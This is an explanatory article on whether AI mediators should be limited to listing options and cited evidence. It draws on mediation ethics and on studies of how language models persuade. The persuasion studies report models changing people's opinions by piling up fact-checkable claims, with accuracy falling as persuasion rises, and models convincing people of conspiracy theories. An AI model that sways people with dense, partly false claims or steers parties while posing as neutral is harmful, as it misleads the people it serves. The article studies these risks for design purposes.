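# AI mediators limited to presenting options and evidence

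## What a mediator does and what the restriction would forbid

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement but cannot impose one. The parties are the people, groups or states whose consent the agreement needs. An AI mediator is software that does some or all of the mediator's work, usually with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A restricted AI mediator may produce only options, cited evidence, maps of opinion or entries in fixed fields. Its designers forbid free-form argument, meaning unrestricted text that gives reasons for preferring one outcome. They do so out of concern that a system able to persuade people to accept a sensible agreement can also persuade them to accept one they would refuse if they saw it clearly.

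### A third party without the power to decide

The United Nations convention on settlement agreements that result from mediation, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, describes the mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Morris-Sharma explains in a lecture on the convention that an arbitrator imposes a decision, whereas the parties to a mediation reach the settlement themselves. The American *Model Standards* (2005), a code of ethics for mediators, also include voluntary decisions by the parties in the definition of mediation. A party that dislikes the terms can walk away and accept what follows, whether that is a lawsuit, a strike or a continued dispute. What each party gets without a settlement is its no-deal outcome, and it compares every proposal with that outcome.

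A mediator can still wrong the parties without having any power over them, and the convention's drafters allowed for that. A court may refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator seriously breached the standards that applied and the party would not have signed without the breach. (The convention covers cross-border commercial disputes only, so a divorcing couple or a dismissed worker gets nothing from it.)

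Mediation can also become closer to deciding partway through a case. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept the answer to himself. He then asked both sides whether they would accept the number, unseen, if they still couldn't agree. They said yes, which gave the number something like the force of an arbitrator's decision, and promptly went back to bargaining. They settled at $270,000 and learned only afterwards that ChatGPT's figure was $275,000. This is one anecdote, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, but a number that they had not seen and no one had argued for seems to have restarted the bargaining.

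### The jobs

A mediator's simplest job is to carry information. Mediators often meet each side privately, in a meeting called a caucus, and take offers and explanations from one side to the other. A related job is to clarify what a party needs, as opposed to what it demands, and help it see its own choices. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI system built for the stage before any joint session, when it holds private conversations with all the negotiators at the same time. The paper compares the system with a human mediator in a quarrel between roommates.

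Mediators also calm people down. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediators with human ones in disputes between a buyer and a seller, and the sellers' emotional intensity dropped after the mediator stepped in. This does not prove that the mediator caused the drop, since tempers also cool by themselves. The Program on Negotiation considers generative AI badly equipped for the strong emotions that come up in mediation, but it offers practitioners' opinion on this point, not measurements.

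A mediator may also propose terms that neither side has put forward. In the same buyer-seller experiment, the AI mediators suggested trade-offs significantly more often than the human mediators did. Compared with the human mediators, they also did better for the seller in cases with more room for trades that help both sides (interaction β = 0.39, p = .04). The researchers suspect that the suggestions produced these gains but leave it to later studies to confirm.

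Finally, mediators persuade. They tell a party that its case is weak, that the offer is good, or that it should sign. This is the job the restriction would forbid. Mediators disagreed about whether persuasion was part of their role long before anyone proposed having software do it.

### Facilitating and evaluating

Riskin's *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996) introduced the terms usually used to describe that disagreement. The EDNY ADR Department's *Crowd Sourcing Mediator Ethics* (2017), a training reader for a federal court in New York, reprints the article. Riskin classifies mediators along two axes. The first is the breadth of the problem they address, from how much one firm owes another to how a whole industry should conduct itself. The second is whether they facilitate or evaluate. A facilitative mediator manages the process and leaves proposals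 and judgments to the parties, while an evaluative mediator assesses the case or proposes terms.

Riskin's worked case is a savings bank that refuses to pay its computer consultants about $30,000 in extra expenses. For a narrow dispute like this he lists the evaluative moves in order of force:

- assess the strengths and weaknesses of each side's case;
- predict what a court would do;
- propose a compromise, gently ("Would you accept $12,000?") or less gently ("I think $12,000 would be a good offer");
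- urge a party to accept, because the figure is fair or because it spares everyone a trial, and perhaps threaten to use whatever clout the mediator has.

A facilitative mediator covers much of the same ground by asking the parties how strong their case is, how long it will take to get to trial, and what it will cost them. Riskin gives three reasons for such a mediator not to offer opinions. An opinion can make the mediator look partial, and parties who expect an assessment are less candid in private about their weak points. The mediator may also not know enough about the law or the business to give a useful opinion.

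The grid has critics. *Mapping Mediation* (1998) argues against calling a neutral's evaluations "mediation" at all. A later post, Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, complains that trainers have turned the two labels into rival models, one good and one bad, and lists Riskin among the scheme's critics. Riskin had allowed from the start that many mediators move around the grid, so the labels describe individual moves better than they describe mediators.

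Limiting AI mediators to presenting options and evidence would not simply make them facilitative rather than evaluative. A system that lists possible settlements is proposing terms, which is evaluative even if it never argues for them. Facilitative mediators also talk a great deal, and Riskin points out in a footnote that their open questions can carry a judgment. "Have you thought about what a jury would make of that email?" is hardly neutral, for example. A strict format would remove the facilitator's questions along with the evaluator's opinions.

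### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means, as a working definition, influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgment. Its boundary with legitimate persuasion is disputed. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls separating the two both important and difficult, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

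The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes guilt trips and nagging, because everyone notices them. One that requires a trick also excludes nagging. Pressure accounts include nagging, but most of their defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure. The working definition combines the first two families. It covers open pressure, such as a mediator bringing back the same offer ten times, only when the pressure wears down a party's judgment. Anyone who considers all such pressure manipulative will find the definition too narrow.

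Under each of these accounts, true statements can still manipulate. Discussing nutrition labels and advertising, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that even purely informational influence might manipulate through the choice of which information to present. A mediator limited to true statements and real options would still have influence because it decides what people see and in what order.

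Some defenders of such influence argue that it is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and has to put one first even when giving both, so they see no reason to object if the surgeon chooses deliberately. The encyclopedia replies that a passenger in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a mediator has to list one settlement first, but that does not justify choosing it for its effect.

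### Why forbid argument

To find terms that both sides will accept, a mediator has to learn what each side wants, what it fears and how little it would settle for. The mediator can use the same knowledge to work out what to say to sway that side. Riskin describes one type of mediator, evaluative and with a broad view of the problem, whose main strategy is to learn the parties' underlying interests and use that knowledge to direct them toward an outcome that serves those interests. At that moment, the mediator alone judges whether the outcome does serve them. Riskin also mentions two earlier researchers, Silbey and Merry, who had observed mediators at work and seemed to him to believe that mediators of every style manipulated the parties into settling. An AI system that talks privately with all sides at once would make the problem more serious because it would hold every party's confidences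 in one place.

In October 2025 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 518, on lawyers who act as mediators. According to *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* (Waldman, 2026), the committee reasoned that parties discount what the other side's lawyer tells them, because they expect bluff, but take a neutral's words at face value. The committee therefore holds mediators to a stricter standard of honesty than advocates. It also tells them not to say that a settlement is in a party's best interest. In Waldman's example, a mediator may predict damages of between $250,000 and $500,000, but may not add that, given the cost and stress of a lawsuit, taking the $400,000 on offer is in the party's best interest.

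This is a mild version of the restriction, written for human mediators, and Waldman doubts that it does much. The committee lets a mediator give a party truthful information that makes it "obvious" whether to accept, so she asks whether the ban restricts anything beyond the mediator's wording. She also objects that a mediator who may not address a party's interests has less to offer, especially to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. In her view, the point of the job is to help people reach an outcome better than their alternatives.

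Both of her objections also apply to software. They raise the questions of how useful a mediator can be if it isn't allowed to argue, and how reliably the ban limits manipulation rather than just sentences that sound manipulative.

### Two towns and a ladder of designs

An invented dispute illustrates these questions. Two towns, A and B, share a reservoir. Both must agree on how to divide the water and who pays for a new pipeline. Four deals are possible. The points show how much each town values each deal overall.

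| Outcome | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 40 |
| Q | 55 | 55 |
| R | 40 | 70 |
| S | 45 | 45 |
| No deal | 30 | 30 |

An AI mediator could take several forms in these two towns, listed below from least to most restricted. This ordering is meant for comparison and is not a standard in the field, though Riskin's list of moves from assessing to urging is a partial precedent.

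1. Free conversation. The mediator may write anything, including that town A should take Q and that its voters will be grateful.
2. Conversation without advocacy. It may ask, explain and summarise in its own words, but may not favour an outcome. It could ask town B what a dry summer would cost.
3. Options with reasons. It lists deals and writes a short case for each.
4. Options and cited evidence in fixed fields. Each deal gets the same boxes, such as water share, pipeline cost and source, and there is no room for anything else.
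5. A map alone. The mediator shows how the townspeople's opinions cluster and where they overlap, and proposes nothing.

Only the fourth and fifth designs are restricted mediators in the strict sense. The second still produces free text, and even a question can favor one side. The third allows whole paragraphs of argument. The lawyer-mediator of Opinion 518 does not fit neatly into any of the designs, because he may converse freely and predict what a court will do but may not make a recommendation.

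The ladder measures how much freedom the mediator has over its words, not how much it influences the parties. A case with human mediators shows the difference. In 2012, several groups of American lawyers were fighting over how to divide their fees from a long series of lawsuits about fibre-optic cable. According to a court ruling in the EDNY ADR Department's reader, the mediators emailed a final proposal that showed each firm only its own group's percentage and let it answer only "Accept" or "Reject". The shares were 87%, 8.5% and 4.5%, and everyone accepted. The emails didn't argue for the figures, but the mediators had hidden the other groups' shares because they thought the lawyers would be more likely to agree if they didn't compare their share with their rivals'.

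## Settlement with and without a mediator who steers

A mediator that isn't allowed to press for an outcome could lose agreements that a pushier one would get. Hardly anyone has measured that loss for AI mediators. The 2026 buyer-seller experiment, for example, compared AI mediators with human ones and did not test whether mediators that argue for an outcome get different results from those that don't. But human mediators differ a great deal in how hard they push, and researchers have compared their results.

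### Small claims and custody in Maryland

The most detailed comparison comes from Maryland. For the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), researchers observed 116 small-claims cases in Baltimore City and three counties as the parties tried to settle on the day set for trial. One researcher coded what the mediator did and another coded what the parties did. The researchers surveyed the 269 participants, including some relatives and friends who came for support, before and after the session. They phoned the participants a few months later and checked court records after a year. The peer-reviewed version, *What works in alternative dispute resolution?* (Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, 2019), calls the design quasi-experimental. Nobody told the mediators how to behave, and the researchers adjusted for differences between cases afterwards.

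The researchers used factor analysis to find which mediator behaviours tend to occur together. In one group, which they call eliciting, the mediator asks the parties what they would suggest, sums up their ideas and asks how each would work for them. In another, called offering, the mediator gives opinions and promotes solutions that did not come from the parties. Some of the analyses also count legal assessments as offering.

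The table gives the study's coefficients for both groups. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The scales differ from row to row, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Outcome | Eliciting | Offering |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the session | 1.21* | −0.14 |
| Parties listened to each other and shared control | 0.33* | −0.08 |
| Mediator controlled the outcome and applied pressure | −0.37* | 0.03 |
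| Satisfied with a fair, workable outcome, same day | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Outcome working and satisfying, months later | 0.40 | −0.42* |
| Changed approach to conflict, months later | 0.83* | −1.28* |
| Return to court for enforcement within a year | −1.05* | 0.01 |

The parties signed an agreement in 57 cases, or 49%. A one-point rise in the eliciting score multiplied the odds of agreement by about 3.4, which would raise an even chance of settling to 77%, though the published figures are compatible with anything from 57% to 90%. On scores built this way, one point is usually close to one standard deviation, an ordinary difference between sessions. The same rise in the offering score would change an even chance to 47%, with a range from 27% to 67%. The researchers did not show that a mediator's opinions are useless for reaching agreement, because 99 usable cases, in a model with 21 variables,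 are far too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Another problem is that the codebook counts summarizing what the parties have agreed, and even handing them a written agreement, as eliciting. A mediator can do these things only when the parties have a deal or are close to one, so eliciting and agreement are probably linked partly because reaching or nearing agreement raises the eliciting score. This explains the last row less well, because the model for returns to court already controls for whether the parties agreed. In that model, a one-point rise in eliciting went with about two-thirds lower odds of returning to court.

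The results for offering come from mild steering. On average, promoting their own solutions made up about 6% of the mediators' actions, and openly backing one side's position made up less than 1%. The court's programme uses facilitative and related styles, so a forceful evaluative mediator would not have fit in. The follow-up interviews, which gave the worst results for offering, are also limited because the researchers reached only 114 of the 269 participants, and those who had felt that the mediator listened to them were more likely to be among the 114.

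The more of the session the parties spent in caucus (private meetings with the mediator), the more they reported that the mediator had controlled the outcome and pushed them into solutions. Time in caucus had no significant link with whether they reached agreement.

A companion study, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), applied similar methods to contested custody and visitation cases, with no lawyers in the room. Maryland sends all such cases to mediation except those involving abuse, so the researchers had no unmediated cases for comparison. Eliciting was again associated with more agreements, and also with more consent orders, in which a court adopts the parents' agreement. Mediators who mainly reflected the parents' feelings and interests got fewer agreements, but combining reflection with asking for solutions had a positive effect overall.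 Mediators' own opinions and suggestions had no significant effect on any outcome in the study.

Some mediators steered more roughly, laying down rules of behaviour, explaining one parent's position to the other, and taking sides. Parents in those cases were more likely to return to court with an adversarial motion, such as one to hold the other parent in contempt. The researchers adjusted for the parents' attitudes before mediation, but they grouped these behaviours together, so the study can't separate the effects of advocacy from those of keeping order. The Maryland evidence suggests that mediators who never get round to solutions reach fewer agreements, but it is much less clear that withholding opinions has the same effect.

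### The American Bar Association's review

Two court programmes in one state provide limited evidence. Wissler and Weiner (2017), in *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?*, explain that mediators often call an approach the best one based on assumptions and anecdotes. In 2013 the American Bar Association set up a task force to review the existing research on mediators' techniques. The resulting report, Wissler's *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (2017), covers 47 studies. Wissler's slides on the review, *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* (2018), list 39 studies of mediation and eight of other processes. The review included studies of any type of dispute, as long as the process was non-binding and the study had data on the effects of the third party's actions.

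The task force sorted those actions into seven categories and looked for their effects on three kinds of outcome. Shack (2017), in *Which Mediator Techniques Are Most Effective?*, lists these as settlement and related results; the disputants' relationship and their views of the mediation; and their lawyers' views of it. Shack writes that the nature of the studies made it hard to draw broad conclusions, so there is no single figure for the value of pressing. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *2017 ABA Report on Research of Mediation Techniques* says each technique is effective "except when it isn't".

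Researchers use different names for the same behaviour, and mediators don't always do what their labels suggest. Charkoudian and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 studies of civil mediation, which found that mediators who called themselves facilitative used evaluative techniques, such as predicting the outcome or suggesting settlement options, in up to a third of cases. A comparison of "facilitative" with "evaluative" mediators may therefore compare two groups that both steer. Wolters Kluwer's *More on Field-Based Mediation Research*, a post by a practising mediator, raises a separate concern that observers in the room change what happens there. That concern applies to the Maryland study, because the researchers avoided the problem with labels by sitting in the room and coding what mediators did.

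An earlier task force, led by Wayne Thorpe and Rachel Wohl, held focus groups with mediation users across the United States from 2006 to 2008, covering civil cases in which the parties had lawyers (Herman, 2018, *Reports of ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Forces*). The *ABA DR Task Force on Improving Mediation Quality Issues Final Report* concentrates on preparation, tailoring the process to the case, analytical techniques and persistence. Analytical techniques and persistence come close to evaluating the case and pressing the parties, but a substantial minority of users and lawyers did not want the mediator's opinion.

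These customers differ from the people in the Maryland small-claims study, where a lawyer attended only 10 of the 116 sessions. Unlike a company with its own counsel, a tenant who comes alone has no second opinion to weigh against the mediator's. That may be one reason the small-claims parties were less happy, months later, with outcomes the mediator had pushed.

### Leverage in international crises

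*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Quinn, Biswas and Wilkenfeld, 2006) distinguishes three styles of mediation between states. In facilitation, the mediator carries messages and helps the parties talk. In formulation, it also proposes terms. In manipulation, it promises aid or guarantees, or threatens penalties, and so changes what the parties stand to gain or lose. The term does not imply deceit, so it covers a government that openly threatens sanctions.

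In the dispute over the reservoir, suppose town B rejects deal P, which is worth 40 points to it, because it hopes to get more by waiting. Without a deal it has 30. The national government offers to mediate and says it will withhold grants worth 20 points from B if the talks fail. This lowers B's no-deal outcome to 10, so B signs. But once the grants arrive, B has the same reason as before to reopen the dispute.

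Beardsley and his co-authors studied crises between 1918 and 2001, using data from the International Crisis Behavior project. Manipulation had the strongest effect on the chance of a formal agreement and contributed most to ending the crisis. Facilitation contributed most to a lasting reduction in tension. One explanation, suggested by the example of town B, is that an agreement that depends on outside pressure may weaken when the pressure stops. Another is that powerful states use their leverage in the crises that matter most to them, and these may be the most likely to recur.

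Experiments can address the second explanation because the researchers choose the mediator's style. Wilkenfeld, Young, Asal and Quinn (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, combined the historical record with experiments in which people negotiated a simulated crisis. Manipulative mediation led to better crisis management than facilitation alone. But people in a simulation do not have to live with the agreement for years, so the experiments are better evidence about whether parties sign an agreement than about whether peace lasts.

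The Maryland surveys are more useful for studying the parties' satisfaction. On the day of mediation, parties who had reached an agreement were more satisfied, and neither eliciting nor offering had a significant effect of its own. Months later, more offering was associated with less satisfaction. A study that ends when the agreement is signed would miss both this and the renewed tension between states.

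The crisis results are less relevant to AI mediators than they seem, because software has no aid to give and no sanctions to threaten unless a government or company backs it. Without that backing, a ban on free-form argument would not remove any such leverage. In these terms, a system that lists possible deals is a formulator.

### What mediators say they do

Working mediators describe steering as part of the job. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 professionals, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Mediators can't enforce anything, so they rely on persuasion and building trust. Much of the persuasion concerns the process, because people have to believe that mediation is worth their time before they will put effort into it.

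Some of the steering concerns the terms of the settlement. Eleven of the 21 mediators spoke of checking whether proposals were realistic as the parties neared agreement. Juan, for instance, asks a party in private, "Could you actually pay this?" Six spoke of making recommendations. Business and small-claims mediators were more directive, which the researchers attributed to their ties to the courts. Divorce and workplace mediators mostly kept to facilitating, and Sophie, who mediates divorces, thinks that pushing people to agree oversteps her role.

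Stephen told the interviewers about a husband who "wanted the wife on the street". He pressed the husband until the couple reached what Stephen considered a fair agreement. A mediator barred from arguing could have asked the husband questions or ended the session, but it could not have told him his terms were unfair. This is probably the best argument for letting a mediator press the parties, but it depends entirely on Stephen's idea of fairness, and his is the only account of what happened.

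Pressing the parties can also backfire. Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students at a school and brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared a background with the Central American students. Jose slipped into Spanish slang with them and began telling them that what they had done was wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled. Caleb blames the judging, but Jose's speaking Spanish with one side probably contributed.

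The things the mediators thought a machine could not supply had little to do with recommendations. Lina named emotion, understanding and trust-building, and added that AI could more easily replace judges than mediators. Owen insisted that only the parties can make the decision. Ivy recalled a session that seemed to go well until the husband wrote to her afterwards that his wife was verbally abusive. She would not have noticed otherwise, and the researchers doubt that people would trust an AI system with such a message. Several mediators do not measure success by agreement. Some of Mike's workplace clients go back to work with nothing in writing, having said what they wanted to say.

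Sophie feels unable to tell people that they overestimate their chances in another process, but she would happily let an AI system give them a probability. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in AI that supports a session without taking it over. Lina, though, had seen an AI system suggest a settlement figure, after which offers clustered around that figure and progress stalled. In Sankary's lease dispute, by contrast, neither side saw ChatGPT's figure until they had settled.

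The researchers also sketched some AI tools but didn't build them. One is a screen that plots each side's position on every issue and suggests a point on which they might agree. If a lawyer made an extreme demand as a tactic, the screen would plot it just like a sincere one, making the gap between the sides look wider than it is. The mediator could remove the demand from the screen only by visibly taking sides. So even a tool that never argues can leave a human to judge who is bargaining in good faith.

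### From human mediators to software

Mediators decide how hard to push after they have seen the case, which confounds most comparisons of their styles. A mediator who pushes only when talks are deadlocked will have a poor settlement rate even if pushing helps, while one who pushes only when a deal is near will look more effective than they are. The Maryland researchers adjusted for the parties' prior attitudes and their behaviour in the room, but they could not adjust for everything a mediator notices.

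The same habit of adapting makes an AI mediator harder to design. In *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution, or settling disputes outside a trial), Sullivan, Shack and Henry observe that skilled mediators may change their emphasis from one case to the next, while an AI system trained to one model may not. A ban on argument fixes one style for every case, including Stephen's. Even if pushing made no difference on average, it could help in some disputes and do harm in others, and a ban would prevent both.

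The larger difference between these studies and a restricted AI mediator is that facilitators talk with the parties. They ask open questions, rephrase insults, and notice when someone has gone quiet. The evidence is therefore relevant to the step from free conversation to conversation without advocacy on the ladder of designs for the two towns. That step seems to reduce agreements modestly at most, at least in court cases like Maryland's. The evidence is less relevant to designs with fixed fields or a map alone, because they remove the conversation too.

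Eliciting, the one approach associated with more agreements in both Maryland studies, consists largely of conversation. A form could copy parts of it by providing a box for each town's proposals, a list of everything proposed so far and a space for reactions. If the software came up with the deals itself, it would be closer to offering than to eliciting. But a form can't easily follow up on an answer. If the mayor of town B typed in the demand she has been making for a year, a human mediator would ask her what the town needs the water for.

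## How conversational AI persuades, and what shorter messages change

Restricting an AI mediator's output makes manipulation harder only if it removes the parts of a conversation that change people's minds. Researchers have looked for those parts mostly by having language models argue about politics with paid volunteers. These experiments show what changes one person's opinion of a proposal, which matters here because a mediator has to change at least one party's opinion to steer the outcome. They can't show whether two parties would reach an agreement, because each person talks alone with a model and has no dispute to settle.

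### Facts and rhetoric

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model that was instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The researchers measured the model's effect as the difference in average opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

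They also gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Another was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. The other six were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, to point out that other people agree, to use devices from parliamentary debates, to listen first and argue later (a campaigning technique called deep canvassing), and to pick freely from all of these.

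The instruction to use evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The runner-up beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than it. The deep canvassing result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding from the Maryland courts that mediators who asked for the parties' own ideas got more agreements. A canvasser listens in order to bring someone round to a fixed position, while a mediator looks for one the person will accept.

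The researchers then measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, across about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence and fewer than 10 otherwise. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so some other effect of the evidence instruction may explain part of its success.

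Tailoring the argument to the person mattered much less. Giving the model a participant's opinions, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, added less than half a point on average. That is mildly reassuring about a mediator that has a lot of information about the parties. However, none of these models was given the lowest offer a person would accept, which is the kind of information a mediator learns.

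In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates shortly before elections in Canada and Poland. More than 1,500 people took part in Canada, according to Polskie Radio, and more than 2,100 in Poland. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding that purpose.

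Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that used rhetoric without facts, whereas a restricted mediator would present facts without rhetoric. If the effects of facts and rhetoric were additive, banning rhetoric would have reduced the Polish chatbots' influence by only about a fifth. They probably aren't additive, because an argument can show why a fact matters. Neither team tested facts without any argument. Still, both sets of results suggest that presenting evidence is a strong way to persuade, and that banning rhetoric may reduce a mediator's influence only slightly if it can still present unlimited facts.

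Suppose the mediator in the reservoir dispute favours deal P, which suits town A. It never tells town B to sign. It only reports the falling level of B's wells, the price of trucked water, the cost of the last drought, the interest on a delayed pipeline, and thirty more such items. Every item could be accurate and sourced, and B's council would still be under heavy pressure to accept P.

### A page instead of a conversation

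Some restricted designs remove the conversation as well as the argument. To measure what conversation adds, Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors had some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message. Talking with the same model was 41% more persuasive than reading its message in one experiment and 52% more persuasive in another. That works out to an opinion change of about seven points from the message and about ten from the conversation, so removing the conversation took away roughly a third of the effect.

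It may take away less than that. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two studies on controversial issues in the United States and found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's team writes that its own finding contrasts sharply with such results, which it says came from smaller studies. Both teams used messages written to persuade. A table listing water share and pipeline cost would probably have an effect of less than seven points, but these experiments did not include one.

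### Shorter and slower messages

A designer could also let the mediator converse freely but limit how much it writes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested such a limit in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's opinions on one of ten British policies, while the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

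The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models were more persuasive than every group. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

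One obvious difference was that the AI models replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI models to the debaters' length and speed. They also gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

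| Persuader | Words per message | Delay per message | Claims per conversation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | 9.7 |
| AI with the cap | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| AI without the cap | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | 13.9 |

(The debaters' claim counts are worked out from the rise after coaching, which was 1.6 claims or 54%.)

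The cap reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (range 2.8 to 5.5), to almost ten points, which was level with the coached debaters. It removed two-thirds of the claims but only about 30% of the persuasive effect, so a mediator with short, slow messages would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater who had trained for the task.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But after coaching, the debaters were as persuasive as the capped AI with fewer than half as many claims, so a designer who cut a mediator's claims from 12 to five could not assume that its influence would fall in proportion.

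The cap also has drawbacks for a mediator. Participants rated the capped AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and about seven points lower on how well they felt understood. A council deciding on a pipeline needs to learn about pipelines, and a length limit cuts useful information along with pressure. The researchers changed the length and the delay together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

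Even a word limit was hard to enforce through instructions. Some models kept exceeding the target and others fell short, so the researchers adjusted the target daily until the average length was right. An actual mediator would need software that cuts off or rejects long messages.

It would also need a limit on the total number of claims. The capped AI made about two claims per message over an average of 6.4 exchanges. At that rate it would reach 37 claims after about 20 messages, or half an hour of its writing time, and a mediation can last for weeks. Nobody has tested whether claims spread out like this persuade as much as claims made in quick succession. Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

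### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

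This decay matters a good deal for elections and public opinion, but it protects the parties to a mediation less, because the persuasion only has to last until they sign. If town B signs deal P in June and has second thoughts the following April, it is still bound. A compulsory wait between the final proposal and the signature would let some of the persuasion wear off. If the 2025 figures applied to mediation, a month would remove more than half of it. Whether they apply is unknown, since a party that has announced its support for a deal may find it harder to back out than a survey participant does.

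Signing is also an act, and people can change their opinions without acting on them. The fourth experiment of 2026 measured a small act. After talking with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about seven. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

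Earlier work had found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so for this experiment the researchers instead told the AI to concentrate on what a donation achieves. A cap on claims might therefore limit a mediator's influence on signatures less than its influence on opinions. This is a guess, because the researchers did not include a capped AI in the donation experiment.

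### Whether persuasion by evidence is legitimate

One can reply that this isn't manipulation. If the mayor of town B changes her mind because she learns what a drought would cost, she has used her judgment, and nobody has misled her. Limiting the evidence she receives would do her a disservice. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* supports this view of how AI persuades. The researchers found no evidence that an AI became less able to talk people out of false beliefs when they described it as an implicitly human expert. They concluded that it persuades through the facts and evidence it provides, not through people's attitudes to AI.

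The reply is good if the evidence is accurate, but often it isn't. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the conditions that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

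The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model told to produce many facts runs short of good ones. This is encouraging for a mediator, because it suggests that a system limited to checked claims could still inform people. It also means that checking the claims would do little to reduce the system's influence.

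People were bad at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that it had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned something as accurate ones were. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* likewise describes chatbots as equally persuasive whether or not they tell the truth. The parties cannot be expected to check the claims themselves, at least not during the conversation.

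The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, accounting for 75% of the variation instead of 89%. Hackenburg and his co-authors take this to mean that quantity matters whether or not the claims are true. This difference is weak evidence on its own because there were only 13 groups to compare, but it fits with participants' failure to spot errors.

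People can deliberately use the same method to spread falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory to a model that argued either for or against it. As the title indicates, models could also persuade people to believe. The researchers later corrected the misinformation given to the group that heard arguments for the theory. So a conversation that persuades through apparent evidence doesn't necessarily lead people to the truth.

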